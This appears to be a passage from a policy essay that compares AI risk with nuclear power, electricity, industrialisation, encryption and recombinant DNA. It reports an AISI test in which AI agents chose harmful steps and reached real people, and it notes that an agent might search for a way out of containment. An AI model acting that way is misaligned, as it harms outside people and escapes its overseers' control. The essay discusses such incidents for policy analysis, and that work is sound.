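Hatz's sample favours her conclusion somewhat. She included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so most were written by people who already thought the comparison worth making. She notes that AI may change so fast that a different part of nuclear history becomes the most relevant before researchers finish studying the first.

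Some of the most useful lessons in her review come from the routine management of nuclear power. One researcher, Ortega, studied how nuclear operators and airlines report accidents and near misses, and recommended that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki is a good example of what happens when they don't. The lesson applies even if a reactor and an AI agent have very little in common, because both industries have companies that would rather not publish bad news.

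Another study, by Ding, looked at when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple ideas were easy to share, but complex systems required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because explaining them could reveal sensitive information. AI companies could have the same difficulty if the best way to supervise an agent also reveals how they built it.

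### Electricity, industrialisation and chimpanzees

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to a different technology, electricity, which took decades to change the economy. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factories became more productive only when their owners reorganized the buildings, work and staff around electric power. A similar delay with AI would give governments time to adapt.

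They accept a nuclear comparison only for accidents, and only with nuclear power, not weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe power stations, because the country with the unsafe station would suffer most from an accident. That incentive is only partly reassuring, because accidents also affect outsiders. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe, and the AI agents of 2026 troubled people with no connection to the companies or institutes running them.

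They answer fears that AI systems will pursue the wrong aims by arguing that a faulty system would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. A robot that stole paper clips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, for example, would not stay in use for long. AISI's experience partly fits this argument, since it stopped the runs and changed its methods. But the agents had reached real people during a test, and AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. Testing is therefore a safe way to find faults only if the system cannot do serious damage during the test.

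Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that they think research could show whether the true risk is zero. Astronomers faced a similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. A risk that is speculative in this sense may still be serious, and the sensible response is to fund research into it.

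A reply called *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rightly objects that a technology can have gradual effects without being continuous with earlier ones. Slow adoption by customers limits AI's effect on wages and output, but not what an agent can do inside the company that built it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede a similar point about misuse in their 2026 essay, writing that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. They propose strengthening society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. These measures would help against a badly behaved agent as well as a malicious person.

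The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel prefers to compare AI with industrialisation. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The writer Ben Thompson argued that if a private company invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every reason to destroy that company. Patel replied in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) that AI, unlike a single-purpose bomb, has thousands of uses, and that several companies can build it, so the government could buy from another.

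Patel points out that the Industrial Revolution also led to terrible weapons, including chemical and nuclear ones. Free societies responded by restricting particular dangerous uses rather than giving the government control of every factory, and he wants them to do the same with AI. He also fears that officials would abuse a law against vaguely defined dangers, for example by treating a model's refusal to help with surveillance as a threat to national security.

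He makes a good case against a government takeover of the whole industry, but his own examples support more than rules about use. The chemical weapons treaty bans making and storing the weapons, and nuclear controls begin with the material. A ban on harmful uses also works best when a person has chosen the use. In AISI's test, the agent chose the harmful steps, so the law would have to cover what its operators should have done beforehand.

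Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, made the most general criticism in 2024. He argued that most analogies about AI risk give people a vivid picture without a real model of how AI systems behave, and that people choose the picture to suit their conclusion. Someone who compares training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may attack its owner when it grows up, could as easily have compared it to raising a golden retriever. Barnett thinks such comparisons can explain an idea but are weak evidence, and that anyone who uses examples to estimate a risk should look for all the relevant ones.

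His criticism is persuasive for comparisons between AI systems and animals or aliens, where nobody has shown that the same causes are at work. It is less persuasive for comparisons between organisations. Managers at Facebook and OpenAI do much the same thing when they weigh a measured gain against an uncertain harm, and officials who cannot see a rival's progress have the same reasons for fear in 2026 as in 1940. Fission and social media are therefore better evidence about how people will handle AI than about what AI systems will do.

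### Cases that people cite less often

Barnett's complaint about selection also applies to the choice of fission and social media. Fission produced the most destructive weapon ever used and social media has a very bad reputation, so anybody who started from those two would expect trouble from AI. Electricity has killed people through shocks and fires, but governments and insurers dealt with most of the danger with wiring codes, product testing and inspections.

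The history of encryption suggests that governments can also be too cautious. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict controls on AI, so their choice of this case is as selective as the choice of the others. They do mention a contrary example, dynamite, whose use in terrorist bombings led Americans to accept more government surveillance.

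Additional cases are useful mainly for testing claims about causes. Officials thought both encryption and fission were dangerous and tried to control the spread of both. They had far more success with fission, which depends on scarce material, than with encryption software, which anyone can copy. This comparison suggests that whether controls last depends more on how hard a technology is to copy than on how dangerous it is. For AI, this favours controls on chips over controls on published models.

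Recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, is the best example of scientists restraining themselves. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments because altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers did not appear.

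The pause succeeded where Szilard's attempt in 1939 had failed, partly because Berg was a leading figure in the field, no war was approaching, and few companies yet had money at stake. Most of the laboratories also relied on public grants, which the government could withdraw. AI companies have private money and strong competitors, so a voluntary pause would be harder to arrange. A public body that paid for the computing power could set conditions, as the National Institutes of Health did.

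Recombinant DNA also comes closer than fission or social media to a technology that acts by itself, since bacteria multiply without anyone's help. The 1976 rules relied on careful staff and sealed rooms, but for some experiments they also required weakened bacteria that were very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. After its own incident, AISI similarly concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. Engineers will find such containment harder to design than the biologists did because, unlike bacteria, an agent with a difficult task might search for a way out.
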